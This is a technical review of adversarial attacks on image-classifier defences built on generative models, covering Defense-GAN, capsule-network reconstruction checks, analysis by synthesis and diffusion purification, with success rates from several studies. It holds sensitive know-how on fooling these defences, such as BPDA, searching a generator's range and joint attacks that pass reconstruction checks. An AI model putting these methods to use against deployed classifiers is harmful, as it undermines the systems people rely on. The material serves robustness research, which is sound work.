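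Jalal and colleagues tried the attack on a classifier that labels celebrity faces as male or female. They allowed a distance of about 1.57 between the two images, so η could be at most 0.78. An η of 0.78 is a root-mean-square error of about 0.007 per number, far below the 0.040 that Sun and colleagues' autoencoder typically made on faces. The classifier gave different labels to 57% of the pairs within the allowed distance.

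However, none of these pairs fooled the complete system. When it received G(z), its search returned a slightly different image, which the classifier then labeled correctly. Jalal and colleagues also report that the attack reduces Invert-and-Classify's accuracy to 0%. Given the face experiment, that figure probably describes a system with a perfect search.

### Defense-GAN from 96% to 3%

Samangouei and colleagues expected Defense-GAN's search to protect it, because an attacker would have to differentiate through every step. Their tests seemed to confirm this. A simple one-step attack reduced one classifier's accuracy to 94.7% when the defence used 25 search steps, but only to 98.8% with 200.

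Athalye and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the original tests. In those tests, a strong attack with no limit on the size of its changes caused errors on only 30% of images with the most vulnerable model and under 5% with the strongest. By their test for gradient masking, the attack must have failed to find adversarial images that existed.

Athalye and colleagues first assumed that Defense-GAN's search was perfect. The defense would then leave any image in the generator's range unchanged, so an attacker would only need an output G(z) that is close to the original digit and gets a wrong label. They found one every time, at an average distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the unprotected classifier. The real search is imperfect and often replaced these images with others that the classifier labeled correctly. They therefore attacked the real system with BPDA,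 which lowered accuracy to 55%.

Jalal and colleagues again searched the generator's range, but looked for images that would still be misclassified if Defense-GAN reconstructed them slightly inaccurately. They used expectation over transformation, adding random noise of a fixed size to G(z) and maximising the classifier's average error over many draws. Copies that differed slightly from G(z) were then usually misclassified too. The attack fooled Defense-GAN on 97% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits.

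| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Search used by the defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original white-box attacks by Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 91.6% to 98.9% |
| BPDA, by Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | 55% |
| Search of the generator's range, by Jalal and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | 3% |
| The same attack with more noise | 200 steps, 10 restarts | 5% |

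The often-quoted starting figure of 96% comes from Jalal and colleagues' summary of the original results.

Both later attacks had a distortion budget of 0.0051, which is an L2 distance of about 4.0 divided by the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 digit. Athalye and colleagues describe it as a root-mean-square distortion "normalized by the total number of pixels". This could be misread as an ordinary root-mean-square error, which would make the L2 distance only 0.14. But they also give the distance for the unprotected classifier as both 0.0019 and 1.45, and these agree only if the smaller number is the L2 distance divided by 784. Jalal and colleagues write out the same formula.

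That change is visible, and nearly three times the distance that fooled the unprotected classifier. It may have made some digits ambiguous to people too. Defense-GAN forced attackers to make larger changes, but its accuracy at this distance was far below 96%.

Defense-GAN did not reject any inputs in these tests, but a reconstruction check would have helped little. Every image in Jalal and colleagues' attack is an output of the generator, so a perfect search would reproduce it with no error. Genuine digits nearly always have some error, so the check would reject them before the attack images.

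Samangouei and colleagues did not include such images in their detection test. They compared clean digits with digits altered by a one-step attack on a substitute classifier. With a thorough search, detection worked well except against very small changes. Replacing the input worked better when the changes were small. The classifier labelled 98.6% of the copies correctly with changes of 0.10 per pixel, and 93.1% with changes of 0.30. The two methods therefore complemented each other against this attack. An attacker who searches the generator's range escapes both, because the reconstruction error stays near zero even when the change is large.

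### Images between the classes

Gradual paths between classes are also a problem for the generator. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) treats the real images of each class as a separate region, with empty space between the regions. An ordinary GAN draws its codes from a single bell curve, which covers one connected region. Because the generator is a continuous function, it can't turn that region into several separate ones, so it must also produce images that lie between the classes.

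Their theorem covers codes drawn from a mixture of several bell curves. If there are fewer bell curves than islands, then however the generator is trained, it gives some images a density above a certain threshold even though their density in the real distribution is below it. Invert-and-Classify can then return one of these in-between images as its copy, and the classifier has seen few images like it in training. Using at least as many bell curves as classes removes this obstacle but does not ensure that the generator learns the right shape. The assumption of separate islands is also doubtful for handwriting, since some people's 4s look a lot like 9s.

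Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) saw such images in practice in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*. BPDA treats the copy as a stand-in for the input, which works badly if the two are far apart. The paper's attack instead estimates how the search result depends on the input. It lets the search finish, moves the code back five steps, and runs the search forward again from there. The attacker then differentiates through only those five steps, so the gradient does not vanish.

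They attacked Defense-GAN on pictures of 3s and 5s. Their pixels ran from −1 to 1, so their distances must be halved to compare them with the others here. When the latent code had 8 numbers, their attack needed an average change of about 2.9, while BPDA needed 5.8. With 32 numbers, their attack needed 2.8 and BPDA needed 3.6. BPDA therefore made Defense-GAN look much more robust than it was, especially with a weak generator.

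Many of Defense-GAN's copies of these attack images were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. Chen and colleagues blame "holes" in the latent space, meaning codes that produce unrealistic images. They added a penalty to keep the search near typical codes, but the generator still produced such images.

A more capable generator did not always help either. Chen and colleagues also attacked a defence that trains one autoencoder for each class and picks the class whose autoencoder copies the input best. When they increased the size of each autoencoder's code from 8 numbers to 32, the average change needed to fool the defence fell from 2.4 to 2.0, because the autoencoder for one digit became flexible enough to copy the other digit. Even so, they found that both defences protected about as well as adversarial training.

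### Adversarial images drawn from the generator

An attacker doesn't need to start from a real image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people but that the classifier labels differently than they do. To find such images, they trained a GAN to generate images of a chosen class and searched its latent codes. For example, to get a 3 that the classifier labels an 8, the search sets the generator's class to 3 and adjusts the code until the classifier labels the image an 8. A second classifier, trained with the generator, must still label the image a 3, and the code must stay near a random starting point so that the results vary.

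Five human workers then labelled each image and could answer "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on real MNIST digits, the majority answer was right 99.6% of the time.

Two of the attacked classifiers came with mathematical guarantees. The stronger one had a proof that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. All the generated images fooled it by design, and people assigned 88.8% of them to the intended class. The proof is still valid because it covers only small changes to digits in the dataset. But the generated images look like real digits, and if they count as real, the classifier fails the safety condition on them even when they are unaltered.

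Song and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained classifiers, this time choosing the wrong label in advance. The table compares their success rates with those of standard attacks that make small changes. The comparison is rough because the standard attacks could succeed by causing any error.

| Classifier with adversarial training | Small changes to real images | Images from the generator |
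|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, male or female (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

None of these systems had a reconstruction check, but a check that used the same generator could reproduce every image exactly. A check with a different generator would show some error, though perhaps no more than on genuine digits. People shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated one about 77% of the time. A reconstruction check can't use the differences they noticed, because an image passes as genuine by resembling a generator's output.

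In a second version of the attack, the search could also add a little noise to the generator's image, giving the form G(z) + d from the earlier discussion of adaptive attacks. On house numbers, noise of up to 0.03 per value raised the success rate from 84.2% to 91.6%. Noise of that size moves a 32 by 32 colour picture a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7.

The attacker failed on some images because people gave them a different label from the intended one or marked them "N/A". Any "N/A" image that the classifier labelled with high confidence was a fooling image that the generator itself had made, with no reconstruction error.

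Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2024), extended the idea with newer generative models. For each digit, they trained a model on shifted, rotated and warped versions of it, then drew images that were both likely under the model and likely to fool a classifier. The images also fooled classifiers that the attack had not targeted. Against one with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, they succeeded 39.2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a standard small-change attack. People still recognised the original digit in 92.6% of the images. A slightly rotated digit is still realistic but can be far from the original in pixel distance, so a classifier that is robust only to small pixel changes is not protected against it. For photographs, they fine-tuned a diffusion model on the picture they wanted to alter.

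### Training on pairs from the generator

If the classifier is the weak point, the defender can use the attacker's images to train it. Jalal and colleagues did this with their overpowered attack. They began with a digit classifier that already had adversarial training against changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance. They then repeated the following loop about ten times:

1. They ran the overpowered attack to find 50 pairs of codes whose images were close together but got different outputs, and adjusted the classifier once to bring the outputs closer.
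2. They ran five more rounds of ordinary adversarial training on the MNIST training digits.

The pairs provided a benefit that the training digits could not. With ordinary adversarial training alone, the classifier eventually resisted every attack on the training digits, but its accuracy under attack on new digits stopped improving at about 90%. The number of generated pairs had to be balanced carefully, because with too many, the classifier could learn quirks of the generator and end up guessing at random on real digits.

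The researchers measured the result with 40-step white-box attacks on real test digits, which were not in the generator's training data. TRADES, in the third column, is a refined form of adversarial training.

| Largest change allowed (L2) | Adversarial training | TRADES | With pairs from the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The improvement at 1.5 is substantial, but the result at 2.5 is a reason for caution. All three classifiers had trained against changes of up to 1.5. When the limit rose to 2.5, the other two lost 14 and 22 points, while the new one lost only about one point. That could be real robustness, but Athalye and colleagues list an attack that hardly succeeds more often when allowed larger changes as one of the signs of gradient masking. Going from 40 attack steps to 100 made almost no difference, but this doesn't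 rule out masking, because extra steps help little when the gradient points the wrong way. An attack designed for this classifier would be a better test.

Even at face value, 96.26% does not meet the safety condition, because it leaves 374 of the 10,000 test digits open to attack and the attacker can choose among them. The distance is also too short. Sun and colleagues' autoencoder typically copied digits with an error of about 2.8, so a check built on it would need a tolerance above 2.8, and labels would have to stay the same over that whole distance. The defender would need both a more accurate generator and a classifier that is robust over longer distances.

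On faces, the same approach made the classifier less confident near the border between the classes. After training, 22% of the pairs found by the overpowered attack still had different labels, down from 57%. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 97%. This is about what one would expect if a continuous generator always has such pairs and training can only make the classifier's output change more gradually across the border.

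Jalal and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs a good generator. With a poor one, the defender has to raise η, and the overpowered attack can then use pairs that no real attacker could produce. Training against those pairs may make the classifier so conservative that it becomes less robust on real images.

Later work accepts the attack's result and looks for better defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats Defense-GAN as broken and credits the break to Jalal and colleagues' search of the generator's range. In *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, Li, Yin and colleagues return to moving inputs towards the real images, and count adversarial training among the most effective defences. Other researchers use a diffusion model instead of a GAN, because it can copy photographs far better than the generators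 available to Jalal and colleagues.

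## Does it help to reconstruct the image from the predicted class?

A class-blind reconstruction check doesn't use the label, so it accepts an image that people read as a 4 and the classifier labels a 9, as long as the generator can copy it. Jalal and colleagues' attack on Defense-GAN used such images.

A class-conditional reconstruction uses only what the model represents about the class it predicted. Suppose the model classifies an image of a 4 as a 9. The check accepts the image only if the system can reproduce it as a 9. If the part of the generator that draws 9s can draw nothing else, it will reproduce the 4 badly and the check will reject the image.

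Reconstructing from the predicted class strengthens the result of the earlier proof. Let G_k be the part of the generator that draws class k, and assume that each of its outputs lies within δ of a real image of class k. If the system labels x as k and accepts it, some code z gives ‖x − G_k(z)‖ < η. By the triangle inequality, a real image *of class k* lies within η + δ of x. The class-blind proof guaranteed only a nearby real image of some class, possibly not k.

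The protection depends on how far apart the classes are. If a 4 is 10 away from the nearest real 9 and η + δ is 6, an attacker must move it by at least 4 before the system will accept it as a 9. If the nearest real 9 is only 5 away, the proof guarantees no minimum change, and a change too small to notice might be enough.

Conditioning on the predicted class helps less against fooling images. It does make the generator's unrealistic outputs harder for an attacker to use. For example, a decoder that can output faint stripes helps the attacker only if it produces them when given the class 9 and the classifier also labels them a 9. But the generator can still produce unrealistic images, and the defender now has to look for them in every class.

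### DARCCC and capsule networks

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) builds this check into a capsule network, where each class has its own low-dimensional vector, called a capsule. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the class's score, and its direction represents how the object looks, such as the slant of a digit. A small decoder reconstructs the picture from one capsule, with all the others set to zero. The decoder receives the correct class's capsule during training, when the network learns to classify and reconstruct the picture at the same time, and the predicted class's capsule in use. It reconstructs the picture in a single pass, without the search that Invert-and-Classify needs.

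Frosst and colleagues also built two convolutional networks with the same number of parameters as the capsule network, to see what the capsules contributed. One divides its last hidden layer into a group of units for each class, sums each group to get the class score, and passes only the winning group to the decoder. The other passes the whole layer, so its reconstruction isn't conditioned on the predicted class.

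They set the tolerance at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on genuine validation images, so 5% of those images fail. They used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (grey 28 by 28 pictures of clothing) and SVHN house numbers. On each dataset, the three networks' accuracies were within two percentage points of one another.

All three checks were good at detecting one-step attacks made on a separate network. When the attacker used the model's own gradients but ignored the check, all three still caught some of the altered digits and clothes, though only the capsule network's check could also detect altered house numbers. Frosst and colleagues then made the attack lower the reconstruction error as well. This attack could pass the checks, but it changed the label less often, especially with the capsule network.

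### How often the joint attack succeeds

Qin and colleagues measured this in a 2019 study of the same three designs. The attack that ignored the check got its chosen label on 86% of digits with the capsule network and 95% with the class-conditional convolutional network, but none of these digits passed the check. House numbers were harder to protect, and the same attack both got its label and passed the check in 46% of attempts on the capsule network and 90% on the class-conditional convolutional network.

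The joint attack did far better. The table gives the share of attempts that got the attacker's label and passed the check.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Convolutional, class-blind | Convolutional, class-conditional | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 71.2% | 68.1% | 33.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.1 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 79.2% |

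(The study's main results give 84.4% instead of 72.0% for clothing. That number also appears in its full results, but for a different attack, so it is probably a copying error.)

Reconstructing the image from the predicted class helped the convolutional network noticeably on clothing but very little on the other two datasets. On digits, it did worse when the attacker would accept any wrong label, with 87.7% of attacks succeeding undetected, compared with 70.5% when the reconstruction didn't use the class. The capsule network did much better than both versions of the convolutional network, so most of the improvement came from the capsules rather than from using the class.

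Part of the capsule network's lead came from its classifier being harder to fool. On digits, the joint attack got its chosen label 50.7% of the time with the capsule network, compared with 98.6% with the class-conditional convolutional network. The capsule network's check was hardly better on digits, where about 66% of the attacks that got the label passed it, compared with 69% for the convolutional network's check. On clothing, its check was much better, and 55% of these attacks passed it, compared with 92% for the convolutional network's.

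Capsule networks on CIFAR-10 provide better evidence that class-conditioning helps. When Qin and colleagues let the decoder use all the capsules instead of only the winning one, detection was worse than with either of the other two capsule designs they compared.

The networks were also tested on digits with ordinary damage such as blur, fog or scratches, which people can still read. The capsule network misread many of these digits, but for any type of damage, at most 4.1% were both misread and accepted. The convolutional networks had trouble with low contrast. The class-conditional one misread 72.0% of the low-contrast digits and accepted nearly half of those errors. Lowering the contrast brings digits closer together in pixel distance, so a reconstruction of the wrong digit can more easily fall within the tolerance.

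### A stronger attack on the capsules

The capsule network's classifier may have looked hard to fool because its gradients were misleading. A capsule network first extracts many small capsules from the picture, and each computes a vector for every class, called its vote. Routing then gives more weight to votes that agree, over several rounds. An attacker who uses the gradient has to compute it back through all of these rounds.

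The attack in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) leaves out the routing. It averages the votes with equal weights, follows the gradient of that average, and then tests the finished image on the real network. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, a standard attack left a capsule network with 17.3% accuracy, and the vote attack reduced this to 4.8%. An ordinary network had 0% accuracy under the standard attack.

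Gu and colleagues then combined the vote attack with the joint attack on the reconstruction check, using clothing pictures and counting any wrong label as a success. The share of attempts that fooled the capsule network undetected rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. In the same experiments, the figure for the class-conditional convolutional network was 81.2%, so the capsule network no longer had an advantage. They expect better attacks to lower the capsule network's robustness further.

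### Has an image that passes stopped being an attack?

Many of the images in the undetected rates above may not be mistakes. When Frosst and colleagues looked at the house numbers that their joint attack had pushed towards the label 0, several looked like 0s. Qin and colleagues later called such attacks "deflected", and in 2020 they designed a system to produce this outcome. It accepts a picture only if it passes all of these tests:

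1. The copy made from the winning capsule is within the tolerance.
2. No other class's capsule gives a closer copy.
3. The classifier gives the copy the same label as the picture.

They trained the network specifically for the third test because it otherwise rejected 33.5% of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures. When attackers could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and the check wrongly rejected 5% of genuine pictures, 28.9% of joint attacks on CIFAR-10 got their chosen label and passed. Attacks designed against each of two other recent detectors succeeded about 98% of the time. On house numbers, having to pass the check lowered the attack's success at getting its label from 96.0% to 69.0%.

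The best evidence for deflection comes from the 2020 human study, in which people gave 69.7% of undetected attacks the attacker's label. This figure counts pictures that all five people labelled the same way, which is a strict standard. But it covers only attacks made without access to the model's weights. Even when these attacks took the check into account, they fooled the classifier only 37.0% of the time, before excluding the ones that the check caught. An attack that transfers from one network to another probably relies on features that both networks use, and people are more likely to see such features. When attackers had full access to the weights, people saw the target class less often. An adaptive attacker usually has that access in these tests, so 69.7% is too high an estimate for the case that matters most.

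The pictures from the earlier studies support the claim for capsule networks on digits and house numbers. In 2019, Qin and colleagues showed randomly chosen attacks on house numbers. Many of those that fooled the capsule network looked like the target digit, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Whether an attack on the capsule network succeeded also depended strongly on how similar the two classes looked, as one would expect if the attacker has to move the picture towards the other class. In the DARCCC experiments, no attack made the capsule network classify a picture of a shoe as trousers.

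An image can pass a class-conditional check without resembling its label, as happened with the convolutional networks on clothing. Frosst and colleagues showed pictures that each network had labelled as trousers after the joint attack, and only the capsule network's pictures resembled trousers. Yet many joint attacks on the convolutional networks' clothing pictures passed the check. These networks' decoders must therefore have been able to reproduce images that did not look like trousers from the "trousers" part of the code, which breaks the assumption that everything the generator draws for a class is close to a real member of that class.

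The size of the allowed changes also matters. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, which is enough to turn many digits into good examples of another digit. Some attacks allowed changes that large would look like the target class whatever defence was used.

An altered image that people now see as a different class may or may not count as an attack, depending on what the system is supposed to prevent. Suppose someone alters a cheque so that a 3 becomes an 8. A machine that reads 8 has read the cheque correctly, but the bank still loses money. No digit classifier can determine what the original digit was, so other controls have to catch this kind of fraud.

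These attacks all started from a recognisable picture and changed it by a limited amount, so the human study provides little evidence about whether an attack that started from random noise would produce a readable digit.

### One generative model for each digit

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduces a defence called analysis by synthesis and tests it directly on fooling images. The system labels an image by finding which digit's generative model can copy it best, so it needs no separate classifier.

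They trained a variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits, using only that digit's training images. To classify an input, the system does the following:

1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random latent codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
2. It gives each digit a score that falls with the squared reconstruction error and with the squared length of the code.
3. It returns the digit with the highest score.

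This design deals with several problems of class-blind checks. The penalty on length discourages codes far from those used in training. Because each model is trained on only one digit, none has to cover the empty space between, say, 0s and 1s, where Bouman and Heskes found their mixture of the two. The design also has no separate classifier for an attacker to fool. Schott and colleagues give the use of such a classifier as a main reason systems like Defense-GAN fail.

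The scores also guarantee that small enough changes to the input can't alter the label. Changing the input by ε can raise the reconstruction error for the correct digit by at most ε and lower the error for any other digit by at most ε. Ignoring the penalty on codes, the label therefore can't change until ε reaches half the gap between the correct digit's error and the next lowest error. If the correct model reconstructs a 4 with an error of 2 and the next best model has an error of 5, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the label. For the full system, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.69 on the MNIST test set, but the guarantee holds only if the search finds the best codes.

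**Confidence far from every digit.** An ordinary softmax would spoil this system's behaviour on static. Suppose the score for 1 is −1,000 and every other digit scores −1,010. All of these fits are terrible, but the softmax depends only on the differences and gives the 1 a confidence above 99.9%. Schott and colleagues therefore add a small constant h to every exponential, so that the confidence in digit k is

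(exp(s_k) + h) / ((exp(s_1) + h) + … + (exp(s_10) + h)),

where s_k is the score for digit k after scaling. When every fit is terrible, h outweighs all the exponentials and each digit gets about 10%. To reach 90%, exp(s_k) must be at least 80 times h. The constant therefore works like a tolerance, because high confidence requires a good copy.

Gradient ascent turned random noise into fooling images by raising a network's confidence in a chosen digit to 90%. This worked on an ordinary network and on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which still labelled 88% of digits correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Both networks were highly confident about images that people could not recognise. Analysis by synthesis did not give high confidence to images unlike its training data. Adding the constant to an ordinary network did not help, presumably because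 that network's scores don't fall as the input moves away from real digits.

This test shows that robustness to small changes does not guarantee resistance to fooling images, since the network from Madry and colleagues was quite robust but was still fooled. It is less convincing proof that analysis by synthesis is safe from fooling images. Schott and colleagues chose h so that the median confidence on genuine test digits was 90%. To reach 90%, an image must therefore fit its digit about as well as the median genuine digit, and a check with that threshold would reject half of all genuine digits. An attacker might succeed more often against a threshold that rejects only 5%.

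Starting from static also makes the attack weak. If the attacker follows the gradient of the reconstruction error, each step moves the static towards its copy, which is probably a readable 1. A stronger attack would search the codes of the "1" model for an output that scores well but that nobody would recognise as a 1. The results include example pictures for the digit 1 but no success rate, so it is hard to say how thorough the search was.

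Against adversarial examples, the results depended on how the attacker could change the image. Across all the L2 attacks they tried, Schott and colleagues needed a median change of 2.3 to fool analysis by synthesis, compared with 1.4 for the adversarially trained network and 1.1 for the ordinary one. Many of the altered digits looked partway between the original digit and the new one. But when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, the system's accuracy fell to 8%. A second version, which first rounds each pixel to black or white, was still 77% accurate.

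More complicated pictures would need longer codes, which made the similar defence that Chen, Xie and Zhu attacked easier to fool.

### Why the method failed on photographs

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, analysis by synthesis labelled only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly. Capsule networks classify CIFAR-10 well, but Frosst and colleagues already expected their check to have trouble with such pictures, because the L2 distance between photographs doesn't reliably reflect what they show. If a photograph of a zebra shifts sideways by the width of one stripe, black and white pixels change places, so the distance is very large even though the picture shows the same zebra. With centred digits on a black background, pictures that are close in L2 distance usually show the same digit.

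Backgrounds are another problem, because the decoder has to rebuild the whole image from the representation of one class, and a "zebra" capsule may not represent the trees behind the zebra. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this approach "seems misguided" for ImageNet. Their 2020 system adds background capsules, which the decoder receives whichever class is predicted. In the version for house numbers, 15 background capsules and one class capsule supply four values each, so only 4 of the 64 values the decoder receives depend on the predicted class. The more of the image the background capsules can represent, the less a good reconstruction shows about whether the label is correct.

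Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found a similar problem in models that give each image a density for every class. Such models learn to encode training images in as few bits as possible. The paper's CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per colour value, or more than 10,000 bits for a photograph. Knowing which of the ten classes the picture belongs to can reduce this by at most 3.3 bits. A model that ignores the class can therefore do nearly as well in training, and training on density alone gave an accuracy of 56.8%. Giving classification extra weight in training raised this to about 84%.

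A wrong label also changes the density too little for a check to detect. A model is 99.999% sure that a picture shows a cat if the density under "cat" is about a million times the density under any other class. That is a difference of 20 bits, and the densities of genuine photographs vary by far more. If an attacker gets the cat labeled "dog", the picture's density under "dog" will therefore still look normal.

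Fetaya and colleagues tested this with an attack that needs no gradients. It starts from a real image of the class the attacker wants and moves step by step towards the image under attack, while still being classified as that class and staying above the density threshold. The attack failed on every digit they tried. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time, ending within an L2 distance of 0.13 of the original photograph, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of genuine test photographs.

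Blending pairs of images from different classes showed why. The density dropped sharply between two digits, and only 0.5% of digit pairs had every blend pass the check. Blends of two photographs had a slightly higher average density than the photographs themselves, and all of them passed. A half-and-half blend looks like a double exposure and has less contrast than either photograph, so the bias towards simple images probably contributed.

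They then pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, because the digits were as easy to read as before, but it again assigned blends a high density. Detail unrelated to the class is therefore enough to cause the failure seen on photographs, even when the classes are easy to tell apart.

Better training might reduce these problems, but Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect model can fail. In their example, almost all the real data of one class lie in a thin shell around a ball, and a few lie inside the ball. The model spreads that class evenly over the ball and the shell. In 784 dimensions, if the shell's thickness is a tenth of the ball's radius, the ball has only about 10^-32 of the total volume, so the model is almost exactly right about where the class lies. But it gives the class too little density inside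 the ball, and labels points there as a second class that also has a few members inside. An attacker can move nearly any member of the first class a short way inwards and get the wrong label, while the density only goes up. Points inside the ball are real members of the first class, so these are adversarial examples, not fooling images. The proof leaves open whether a very good class-conditional model of photographs could reject fooling images. Classifiers built from diffusion models choose the label that fits best, as analysis by synthesis does, but they start with a much better model of what photographs look like.

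## Do diffusion models make the check stronger?

Diffusion models copy photographs far better than the GANs and autoencoders in the earlier experiments, so a defender who uses one can probably set a lower tolerance for reconstruction error. But some ways of copying with a diffusion model can reproduce almost any picture, and a check built on them would accept static as readily as a photograph. Whether a small error still means a real image is nearby therefore depends on how the model makes the copy. Most experiments with diffusion-based defenses concern adversarial examples, so they are only indirect evidence about fooling images.

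### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns from noisy pictures. During training, a network receives a mixture of a picture x and random noise e,

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · e,

and learns to predict e. Over a series of steps, often 1,000, α falls from 1 (no noise) almost to 0 (nothing but noise). To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise as it goes.

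A diffusion model can copy an existing picture by adding noise up to an intermediate step and then removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a defence called DiffPure, which does this up to some step t* and gives the copy to a classifier. This is called purification, because the classifier reads a cleaned copy instead of the input. DiffPure has no gate, so it classifies every input, but a defender could turn it into a reconstruction check by measuring the distance between the input and the copy.

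The choice of t* is a trade-off, because with no noise the copy still contains anything an attacker has added, and with all 1,000 steps it is unrelated to the input. Nie and colleagues mostly used about 100 steps for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet. On the usual schedule, 100 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 43 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, while the attacks they tested changed each value by at most 8.

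Nie and colleagues prove that the added noise always brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to the distribution of clean ones, but the theorem doesn't establish how close they are after 100 steps. Suppose an attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255, which moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. The noise hides the change at each pixel, but someone who knew both versions could still tell them apart by adding up the evidence from every value, because the two are about 10 standard deviations of the noise apart (1.74 divided by 0.17). The defence works only if the denoising network, which has no access to the attack, removes what is left of it along with the noise.

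A second theorem bounds the distance between the copy and the clean picture by the sum of the attack's size, a term that grows with the noise, and a term that depends on the network. For CIFAR-10 at 100 steps, the noise term alone is at least 13, equivalent to an average error of about 0.24 per value. The bound is therefore much too loose to help a defender choose a tolerance.

In the experiments, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily as t* increased, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) found the same pattern with a stronger attack. The best amount of noise is still unsettled. *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that on web-shop pages the robustness came from the overall noise level, while adjusting the noise to each input added none.

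### What a small error means

With a perfect denoising network, DiffPure would satisfy premise 1 of the argument for the check, because every copy would be a real image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, give a formula from earlier work for the probability that the copy of an input x is a particular image r. It is proportional to

p(r) · exp(−‖r − x‖² / (2s²)),

where p(r) is the density of r among real images and s is the noise level, here 0.17. The formula strongly favours real images close to the input. One at a distance of 2.0 is about 1,300 times as likely to be the copy as an equally common one at 2.1. An ideal model therefore acts like a slightly random search for the nearest real image. If the nearest real image to some static is 12 away, the reconstruction error is at least 12.

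Trained networks differ most from this ideal when there is little noise. The network is trained only on noisy versions of real pictures. Static with a little extra noise resembles none of them, so nothing in training determines what the network does with it. The network also has only a few steps to change the picture, so the copy probably stays close to the static and the error is small. More noise makes the input more like the training data, but it also makes copies of genuine photographs less accurate, so the defender has to raise the tolerance. The set of possible copies is the same for every input with a GAN, but with a diffusion model it depends on the input and on t*, so an error of 3 after 20 steps is much weaker evidence of a nearby real image than an error of 3 after 150.

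Leaving out the fresh noise makes the check weaker. The process then follows a fixed path from starting noise to picture, and a program can trace it in either direction. Jiang and colleagues describe how some detectors of AI-generated pictures run this process backwards from the input to its starting noise and then forwards again. With exact calculation, the round trip returns any input unchanged. The starting noise has as many numbers as the picture, so the range is no longer a thin slice of the image space, and static has a code just as a photograph does. Real programs take a limited number of steps and leave some error, but that error measures the inaccuracy of the calculation, not the distance to the nearest real image.

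A defender could also check whether the starting noise has a typical length. For CIFAR-10, the noise is a vector of 3,072 numbers whose length should be about 55, rarely more than 2 above or below. But an attacker would only have to match that length to pass, which was also the weakness of the typicality test for densities.

Like the earlier generators, even a well-trained diffusion network probably copies plain images too well, even when plenty of noise is added to them. If the input is flat grey, all the variation in the noisy version is noise, and the network should remove nearly all of it. Broad coloured bands are probably nearly as easy to copy.

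### DiffPure before and after better attacks

DiffPure's original results were the best of their time. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, it kept 70.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. It also worked better against attacks that its competitors had not been trained on. When an attacker slightly bent the picture instead of changing its colours, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against small colour changes kept 4.8%.

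Nie and colleagues also compared several generative models as purifiers, using a classifier that decides whether a celebrity is wearing glasses. They attacked each system with BPDA, which ignores the purifier when it computes the gradient. Accuracy was 10.8% when the system searched a GAN's latent codes for the closest copy, 75.0% when an encoder chose the code, and 90.6% with diffusion. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a reason to discount part of diffusion's lead. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean pictures, so a gradient that ignores those changes points in a poor direction. BPDA works much better against simple filters and JPEG compression, which barely change a picture.

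When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps in their original experiments, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, though accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. In hindsight, the drop looks like a warning, because it would also be expected if the randomness had merely made the attack less effective.

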